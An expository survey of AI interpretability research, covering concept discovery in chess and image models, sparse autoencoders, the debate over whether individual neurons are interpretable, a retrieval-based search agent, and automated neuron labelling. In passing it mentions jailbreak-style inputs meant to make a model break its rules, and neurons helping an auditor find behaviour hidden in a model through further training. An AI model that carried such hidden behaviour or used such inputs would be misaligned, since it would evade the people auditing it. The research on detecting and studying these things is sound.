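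The names and descriptions are less reliable, because the score depends only on the code. DeepSeek's library includes "Bishop blocked by own pawns" as a sign that the player with the bishop is winning, although chess books teach that such a bishop is a weakness. The function passed because it is true more often in winning positions, but the blocked bishop is not a good explanation for the advantage. Players who still have a bishop and central pawns may tend to be doing well.

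Many of the functions also aren't concepts, if a concept is a unit with nothing irrelevant in it. One of GPT-5.5's functions, "Material-parity forcing gain or mobile bishop pair", is true if either of two unrelated conditions is met. Of Fable 5's 20 functions, 19 combine several ideas. In the two highest-scoring libraries, 76 percent of the functions use at least two chess ideas, compared with 32 percent in the two lowest-scoring. BinProp's test may therefore reward functions that are harder for a person to learn.

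A bigger limitation is that a function can predict Stockfish's evaluation without resembling anything Stockfish computes. Press and Golubev say their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's reasoning. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connect a language model to a chess network's internal representations. Their system, QUEEN, plays at the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its own moves. Its explanations at least draw on what the network represents, but that doesn't guarantee they are faithful, and prose is harder to test than a function.

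BinProp is also likely to find mostly concepts in M∩H, because language models learn about chess largely from what people have written. Material advantage and the bishop pair appear in most of the libraries. A few functions are stranger. One by GLM-5.2 compares the value of the pieces on only the 16 central squares. One by Opus 5 is true when the share of moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Players know what it is like to have no safe moves, but they don't calculate that percentage. It is unknown whether either idea is new to people, because Press and Golubev measured how unusual a function was only by comparing it with the other models' functions.

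Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that experts and language models can only propose concepts they already know. They describe a study of what makes people click on news headlines, among other questions about text. An algorithm extracted features from a network's activations, and a language model described the ones that predicted the outcome. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model for ideas. The equivalent in chess would be to extract features from a network such as Leela Chess Zero, have a language model write a function for each, and run BinProp's test on those functions.

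## Finding features without labels in image and language models

Peng, Movva and colleagues studied headlines using features that an algorithm had found by searching a network's activations without labels. Early algorithms of this kind worked on photographs. They removed the need to collect example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, by hand, as TCAV users must.

### Grouping patches of photographs

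*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (automated concept-based explanation). To find out what an image classifier uses to identify police vans, ACE starts with about 50 photos of them. It cuts up each photo three times, into roughly 15, 50 and 80 patches, so that both a whole door and the lettering on it can become patches. It enlarges each patch to the size of a full photo, surrounds it with grey and runs it through the classifier.

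ACE then groups the patches by their activations at one layer, using k-means. This algorithm places 25 centres among the activations, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. ACE discards the patches furthest from their centre and calculates a TCAV score for each remaining group, as if a person had collected it. For police vans, the police logo mattered and the asphalt under the van did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball.

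The researchers tested whether the groups looked coherent to 30 people. Each question showed six patches, five from one group and one from another, and participants picked out the odd one 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for pictures that other people had grouped by hand. Naming the groups was harder. When participants described a group in one word, an average of 56 percent used the most common word or a synonym of it.

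ACE finds groups that people recognise, but only such groups can pass the intruder test. If a network relied on a pattern that people can't see, the patches that share it would look random to them, and the group would fail the test. ACE also can't find a concept that doesn't fit in a patch, such as the symmetry of a whole building.

Another question is whether the groups account for everything the classifier does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of this in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They reduce the activations at one layer to a score for each concept, train a small network to rebuild the activations from those scores, and let the rest of the classifier continue from there:

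$$\text{completeness} = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{network}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy. If the classifier is right 90 percent of the time, guessing is right 10 percent of the time, and predictions from the concept scores alone are right 74 percent of the time, then completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8. A complete set of directions can still mean nothing to a person, so the researchers separately reward concepts whose best-matching patches resemble one another.

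### Descriptions that tell pictures apart

ACE needs class names to collect its photos, and an astronomer with a new set of galaxy images may not have any classes yet. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, do without them. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, produces several descriptions of each unlabelled image. CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image, then scores each description $c$ of image $x$:

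$$R(c,x) = \log \frac{\exp(s(c,x)/\tau)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(s(c,x')/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is CLIP's measure of the match, the sum runs over all images in a batch, including $x$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the score separates good matches from poor ones. Suppose there are three bird photos. "A bird" fits all three equally well and scores log(1/3), or −1.10. If "a bird with a red throat" has a value of $s/\tau$ that is 2 higher for its own photo than for the others, it scores −0.24. The score therefore favours details that distinguish an image. The researchers pair high- and low-scoring descriptions of the same image, train the model to prefer the better ones and repeat the process for ten rounds.

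They test the concepts by collecting them in a fixed list, scoring each image on how well it matches every entry, and training a simple classifier on those scores. Only this last step uses labels. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on five of the eight datasets.

| Images | Best of four earlier methods (%) | Descriptions before training (%) | Descriptions after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
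| Plants and animals | 73.9 | 71.2 | 85.0 |
| Galaxies | 53.6 | 54.1 | 66.5 |
| Signals from gravitational-wave detectors | 83.1 | 60.8 | 83.6 |
| Skin lesions | 71.0 | 65.3 | 79.3 |
| CT scans of organs | 78.9 | 68.1 | 91.4 |

Across all eight datasets, the method beat the best earlier one by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and training added an average of 14.6 points. In a comparison on 39 images, people preferred the trained model's concepts to the untrained model's about 96 percent of the time.

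The researchers trained the model only on photos of plants and animals, but it improved most on CT scans. It can't have learned anything about organs from those photos, and more likely learned a general habit of writing specific descriptions. The procedure also uses CLIP scores to find concepts that describe images, and doesn't look for the concepts that another network uses. Because the model writes in ordinary language, it is poorly suited to finding anything in M−H.

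Finding features without labels can reveal a human concept that nobody thought to check. In a collection of skin photos, coloured calibration patches appeared alongside harmless lesions, and a classifier learned the association. It misclassified 74.9 percent of malignant lesions in photos with a patch. Xiang and colleagues used the discovered concepts to find and remove the training photos with patches, which reduced the error rate for these lesions to 59.9 percent.

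### How a sparse autoencoder works

K-means puts each patch in exactly one group. This is too crude for a language model, whose activations for one word may have to represent its meaning, its grammar, the language and the topic all at once. A sparse autoencoder can express one list of activations as a sum of several features. It has two parts:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d f + b_d$$

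The encoder turns the activations $z$ into a much longer list $f$, which contains the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's vector, a column of $W_d$, and adds the results to get $\hat{z}$, an approximation of the original activations. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

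$$L = \|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term penalises errors in the approximation, and the right-hand term penalises the total strength of the features, so that most strengths stay at zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each feature's vector has length 1, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by using tiny strengths and long vectors.

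Suppose a layer computes two numbers, and the dictionary contains three features with the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 × A + 4 × B, and they also equal 5 × C. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in one case and 5 in the other. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours C alone. (A strength of 4.95 would have an even lower loss, because the penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate what it finds.)

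The example also shows why researchers wanted such a tool. The layer has two neurons but represents three features, and the first neuron's activation is 3 even though feature A is absent. Someone who studied only that neuron would see it respond to both A and C, which may be unrelated. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Most researchers accepted superposition as the explanation, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the two are different, since polysemanticity is something researchers observe and a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

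In an early demonstration in 2023, researchers split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into thousands of features, including some for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed that feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. They also found features for more abstract things, such as security flaws in code.

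No one specified these concepts in advance, but people or other language models still had to look at the texts that activated each feature and decide what it represented. The dictionary was also incomplete. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them.

### Do the features belong to the model?

An autoencoder starts from random parameters, so a simple check is to train it twice on the same model and data. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Two runs with a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their features. Autoencoders with the loss function above were more consistent between runs than a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of features active.

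The other 70 percent may still be real. One run might have a feature for Spain and another for Italy, while another run has one for southern Europe and one for football, and both dictionaries may describe the activations well. But nobody can treat such a dictionary as a list of M. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating it as one useful way to divide up the activations.

More worryingly, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some methods that intervene in a network can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. The usual analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the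 researchers had deliberately left out the correction for running many tests at once.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that an automatic test rated sparse autoencoder features from random and trained transformers as similarly interpretable. The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. If the word "Paris" produces a distinctive list of activations, an autoencoder can learn a "Paris" feature even though the network has learned nothing about Paris.

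Kim found the same kind of failure in saliency maps. A feature that people can easily describe is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. Interventions are better evidence, because amplifying a feature in a random network could not make the network produce coherent text about being a bridge. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

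The features also appear to leave out information that the language model's predictions depend on. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much the predictions worsen when an autoencoder's approximation replaces the original activations at a single layer. They usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

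Simpler methods often recognise known concepts as well as sparse autoencoders do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with probes trained on raw activations, including in difficult cases with few or mislabelled examples. The features gave no consistent advantage. However, these probes need labels, and the main attraction of autoencoders is that they might find concepts nobody has labelled.

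Some methods produce a long list of concepts without labels and with less computation. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) train nothing. They run every word or word fragment in a language model's vocabulary through the model separately and record only whether each activation is positive or negative. For a word such as "France", they find the words with the most similar pattern of signs and divide them into groups, which separates capitals like Paris from countries like Spain and Italy. Each group counts as a concept if its members share more signs than expected by chance.

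The method found between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts, depending on the model and the layer. Flipping the signs of a concept's activations made the model less likely to produce the corresponding words, so the patterns do affect its output. But the number of concepts found is a poor measure of how much a model knows. In Gemma 3-4B, the method found 480,798 concepts in the table that turns words into their initial activations and only 422,645 after many layers of processing, even though the table can represent only relationships between individual words. Two groups also counted as separate concepts unless they shared at least 90 percent of their combined members.

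### The return to single neurons

If the dictionary is the problem, researchers could study the neurons directly instead. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped develop early methods for studying neurons at OpenAI, argues for this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that the field misread the evidence that made it give up on neurons.

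Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. The people who first studied the network understood hardly any of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames a design that made the deeper layers learn badly. He retrained the network with standard design improvements, keeping the size and data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

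He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition occurs when networks have too few neurons, neurons in the small versions should respond to unrelated things. Instead, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for this network, though it doesn't rule out superposition in others.

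For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

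The new figure depends a lot on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as a single job that has branched out. That is reasonable for someone who watched the neuron develop, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could just as reasonably count two. Cammarata accepts that the percentages change with such choices and with how many weak activations one includes.

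### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this difficulty by asking what a neuron does to the output rather than what makes it respond. Both were at Anthropic, Shone as part of a fellowship programme. The neurons in question belong to the part of each layer called the MLP, which processes each word's activations separately. It adds its results to the residual stream, a running list of activations that later layers read. Each neuron contributes

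$$a \cdot w$$

where $a$ is its activation for the current word and $w$ is a vector that training has fixed. The text changes how much of $w$ the neuron adds, and whether it adds or subtracts it, but never the direction of $w$ itself.

For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to write "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The usual test would classify this neuron as polysemantic because it is active on unrelated topics, even though its effect is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

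This is a stronger result than Cammarata's estimate because it links each neuron to the model's output, and the researchers also tested their conclusions by switching neurons off. But it answers only the narrower question of what each neuron adds to the output. A neuron that adds "John" adds a single thing, but the name occurs in two unrelated subjects, so knowing that the neuron is active doesn't reveal whether the model is dealing with software or scripture. A person who wants to know what the model recognises in a text may still have to combine several neurons. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact.

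In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features for tracing which parts of a model produce a particular output, and found that neurons allow equally sparse explanations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

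Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry the results of many layers in relatively few dimensions, so compression is much more necessary there, while superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between concepts. If this is right, sparse autoencoders may still be useful for the residual stream, where many researchers apply them.

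### The case against clean neurons

Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay, according to the same news report. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the field can't yet explain even 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

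Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each word to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and the rest stay idle. The researchers kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, by only 2.9 percent. They also found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, but they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

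In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai objected that the sparsity figures came from one model. The group measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token (a word or part of a word), allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token rose with model size in every family that didn't use a mixture of experts.

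| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient but still requires 12 percent.

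These results are stronger evidence against the claim that networks are easy to understand than against the claim that neurons have clear meanings. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had exactly one job, an explanation that listed them all would be too long for anyone to read. The group plans to test Cammarata's figure of 90 percent but has not yet done so. The number of neurons needed also grows more slowly than model size. The largest Gemma 3 has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but needs about 20 times as many neurons.

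Average loss can also miss rare but important behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers originally wanted to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A neuron that matters once in a million words barely affects the average, so removing weak activations could look harmless and still remove the part of the model that somebody most needed to understand.

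For now, the evidence supports starting with neurons, particularly to explain what a model is about to write. It doesn't show that single neurons capture everything the model knows, and Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### An agent that searches by retrieval

A language model can also do the search itself. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) suspected that trained tools such as sparse autoencoders mostly store a compressed, incomplete version of their training data, so they kept the data and built an agent to search it. Their method, HARP, has a database of 26 million lists of activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B, each stored with the surrounding text. The agent uses GPT-4o-mini and receives a list of activations $a$, but not the text that produced it.

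The agent retrieves the most similar activations and reads the texts stored with them. If many are about music, it averages those activations to get a concept vector $u$ of length 1, then removes that direction from the original:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The agent searches again with $a'$ and accepts the concept only if music has disappeared from the results. The next search may bring up something the dominant theme had hidden, such as radio charts. A person can inspect every search and every vector, so the agent's conclusions are easier to check than an unsupported answer.

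The researchers tested HARP on 200 summaries of bills in the US Congress and 200 short Wikipedia passages, all with reference concepts written by people. They averaged the activations over each passage and used each method to name five concepts. GPT-5-mini then judged how many of the main concepts the answers covered. They also compared HARP with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

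| | Sparse autoencoder | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Activations used | about 1 billion, for training | 26 million, stored in the database |
| Coverage of main concepts, relative to the autoencoder | 1 | 1.9 |
| Near-duplicates among the five concepts | below about 10% | below about 10% |

HARP's coverage was also 1.6 times that of the activation oracle, which repeated itself more often. In a separate test, the researchers used concept vectors to steer what the model wrote, and HARP scored about ten times as high as the autoencoder.

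The comparison favours HARP in some ways. HARP did poorly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal texts, so the researchers added some, none of them from the test. They rightly regard this flexibility as an advantage over an autoencoder, which would need retraining, but it also means they fixed a weakness in HARP that the test had exposed. The autoencoder was trained on activations for single tokens and may handle an average over a whole passage badly. The judge also saw the autoencoder's features as short, often vague descriptions, which may explain part of the gap.

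The reference concepts describe what each passage is about, so the test measures how well a method recovers human topics from activations. HARP suits this test because it looks for a theme that GPT-4o-mini can recognise in human texts. If Gemma had a concept that people lack, the agent might retrieve the right examples but see nothing in common between them and move on.

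## Labels for neurons and features written by language models

HARP depends on GPT-4o-mini to name whatever it retrieves, and most other searches without labels also use a language model for naming. They do so mainly because there are too many features for people to name. At one minute per feature, a person working full-time would need about 280 years to name the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

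### From examples to a score

The usual procedure goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI and had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, explain how it works. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most strongly. GPT-4 received these texts with the neuron's activation for each token and wrote a short description, the automated label. GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activations in a set of texts from the label alone. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a$ and the predicted ones $s$:

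$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar{a})(s-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar{a})^2 \, \sum (s-\bar{s})^2}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the neuron's activity scores about 0.

Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". In a short text, the activations might look like this.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from the label |
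|---|---|---|
| From | 0 | 0 |
| 2000 | 10 | 10 |
| to | 0 | 0 |
| 2001 | 0 | 10 |
| they | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2 and 4, the numerator is 60, and the two sums in the denominator are 80 and 120. So $r$ = 60/√9,600, or about 0.61. But if the text had not contained "2001", the same wrong label would have scored 1, the maximum.

Correlation measures only whether the label predicts the neuron's activity. Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score, which measures whether the predicted activity would have the same effect on GPT-2 XL's output:

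$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{predicted}}$ is how much the model's next-token predictions change when the researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones. $D_{\text{average}}$ is the change when they instead use the neuron's average activation, which removes all the information the neuron carries. If these are 0.05 and 0.20, the score is 0.75. This test takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

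Most of the labels were bad. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply for larger models. They rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label using the neuron's responses to them.

The researchers also got much higher scores by changing what they labelled. They started from a random direction in the space of activations, then repeatedly labelled it and adjusted it to fit the label better. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. This is a good way to find directions that are easy to describe, but the score only measures how well a label matches a direction, not whether the model uses that direction.

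Labelling has since become very cheap. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than one cent per label in either case. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000, or about 13 cents per label. The main difficulty is therefore now finding out which labels are right.

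### An audit of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested some of OpenAI's most successful labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using a random sample of 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of texts for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent valid, and threw out the rest.

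The neurons were active for only 64 percent of the phrases that fit their labels (the precision). Of the phrases that activated a neuron, 50 percent fit its label (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. For example, GPT-4 had labelled one neuron as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists. It was active for Einstein but not for Stephen Hawking, and it was active in a sentence about a software engineer that contained no name.

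Huang and colleagues use the neuron for "2000" to illustrate how such labels can get high scores. OpenAI's score used ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 percent, so the random texts would almost never reveal the error. The strongly activating texts might, because a text that mentions 2000 is fairly likely to mention 2001 as well. The argument is stronger for labels whose wrong half rarely appears near the right half. A test that deliberately includes "2001" will find the error, which a random sample may miss.

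The audit counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, which seems too low a threshold for testing labels that were meant to describe strong activations. A higher threshold might well improve recall, because many of the activations that the labels didn't cover could be weak. But it could only lower precision, since fewer of the phrases that fit a label would then count as activating the neuron. The low threshold therefore doesn't explain why the labels predicted activity that did not occur.

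Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect what the model writes. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers can run this prompt again with some neurons set to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year in the prompt, the answer should change to 2001.

The researchers never found a single neuron that could change an answer in this way, so they changed groups of neurons with similar labels. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words did far better, so the layer did contain neurons with an effect, but choosing by label missed them.

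These results concern a 2019 model and labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, so we can infer little about current labels from the percentages. But the weakness in the scoring remains. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, from August 2026, labels features of models that process images and text. It gives a language model up to five strongly activating examples, has it write a one-sentence label, and calculates an F1 score from further activating examples and random ones. Showing the language model which parts of each image the labeled model attended to raised the F1 score by about 0.2. But a much too broad label would still score well, because random examples rarely fit even a broad label.

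### Goodfire's agents

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents label the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model whose sparsity they measured (see the previous section). Bills and colleagues had given GPT-4 a fixed list of examples, but an agent can run experiments on a neuron before settling on a description. In one similar system, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026), an agent called InterpAgent directs one program that finds features and another that explains them, then tests and refines the explanations.

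Goodfire tested its descriptions by giving them to a separate language model, the judge. In the detection test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire somewhere in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

The judge's accuracy sounds better than it is because most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time about both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly pick about 5,000 others, so only about 2 percent of its picks would be right. Random text also makes the task easy because it contains few closely related passages. For example, the judge would need passages about Utah to tell whether a neuron responds to Colorado or to the American West in general.

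The simulation test resembles OpenAI's more compute-intensive score. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in the activations that the judge predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. If switching a neuron off raised the model's loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was repairable, the predicted activations would lower the loss by about 0.006.

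The figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of their activations, and that descriptions of the neurons are also most precise there. The restriction is therefore reasonable, but someone who cares about rare behaviour may also need to understand the weaker activations.

In the input synthesis test, the judge used the description to write text that would activate the neuron. The text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is impressive because the judge had to invent it rather than recognise an existing example. However, a description can pass this test even if it is too narrow. If a neuron responds to every American state, a judge given the description "Colorado" could still write a passage that activates it strongly.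 The detection test is more likely to expose that error, so the two tests are more convincing together.

Mode classification deals with neurons that have several roles, or modes. To find the modes, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron to fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped the cases that worked in similar ways. Even a neuron with one dominant mode can have others. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "tornado", so a description that mentions only Colorado would be right nearly every time the neuron fired but wrong in the tornado cases.

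The researchers included random directions as a baseline in this analysis of neurons' roles. This was necessary because automatic tests have rated features from untrained networks about as interpretable as features from trained ones. If random directions had roles as few and as clear as those of neurons, the result would reflect the grouping method rather than the neurons.

All of these results also depend on the texts used in the tests. testingthewaters wants to see the same tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

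### Right about the input, wrong about the effect

Shone and Dunlap point out that the automated label for the neuron that makes Llama 3.1 8B write "John" doesn't include the name. The label describes the texts that activate the neuron, which is all the procedure was designed to do. Someone searching the labels for neurons with this effect would not find this one.

Goodfire's simulation test might not catch this mistake, even though it measures the effect on the model's output, because it uses the description only to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron always adds the same vector, in varying amounts. If a description correctly predicts when the neuron is active and how strongly, filling in those activations adds the right amount of "John" even if the description doesn't mention the name.

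OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that these labels describe when a neuron is active but not how it affects the model's output. A neuron that is active at full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases, but someone who wanted to change the model's behaviour would need to know which it was.

Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron that looked more confusing than it was because the labelling tool used only the preceding text. The neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Some tools ignore the following text on purpose. *NeuronScope*, from January 2026, tells its labelling agent that a description can't depend on words that come after the activation, because the neuron has no access to them. That is true,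 but a neuron can still help predict the next word, and the words that follow are often the best clue to what it predicts.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a faithful description should cover both the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap similarly select neurons for practical use by combining the automated labels with the texts that activate each neuron and a reading of its output vector. In their tests, neurons chosen this way could steer a model about as well as trained methods, and could help an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model through further training.

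### Other ways a label can fail

Many labels are too vague to be clearly wrong. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether this includes all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. BinProp's chess functions show that this removes the ambiguity, though a precise function can still combine unrelated ideas.

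A vague description can also hide that a neuron responds to several things, because a broad enough phrase covers them all. NeuronScope tries to prevent this with a second agent, which splits a description into separate conditions that can each activate the neuron. This helps only if the original description mentions all of those conditions.

A neuron may also have no clear function. The procedure always finds some texts that activate it most, and a language model can nearly always produce a description of something they have in common. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, from March 2026, points out that the highest activations of such a neuron may be no more than average levels. Its method creates new inputs that contain the supposed concept and measures whether the neuron responds. This is a sensible safeguard, because a pattern that appears in a few examples only by chance should disappear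 in new ones.

The choice of texts affects the label too, as the choice of photos did for the neuron labelled "pool table" with one set and "horse" with another. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of automated labelling, reports that labels are also highly sensitive to the instructions and to which language model writes them. Two different labels for one neuron may therefore come only from differences in the texts, the instructions or the labelling model.

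The hardest case for automated labelling is a concept in M−H. OpenAI says in its summary that a neuron might represent something "that humans don't understand or have words for". A language model would still produce a label, probably the nearest human idea. If that idea covers most of the examples, the label will score well, and the remaining examples will look like noise. Better scoring can't fully solve this, because a mediocre score may mean that the neuron has no clear function, that the label is poor, or that no existing words fit the concept.

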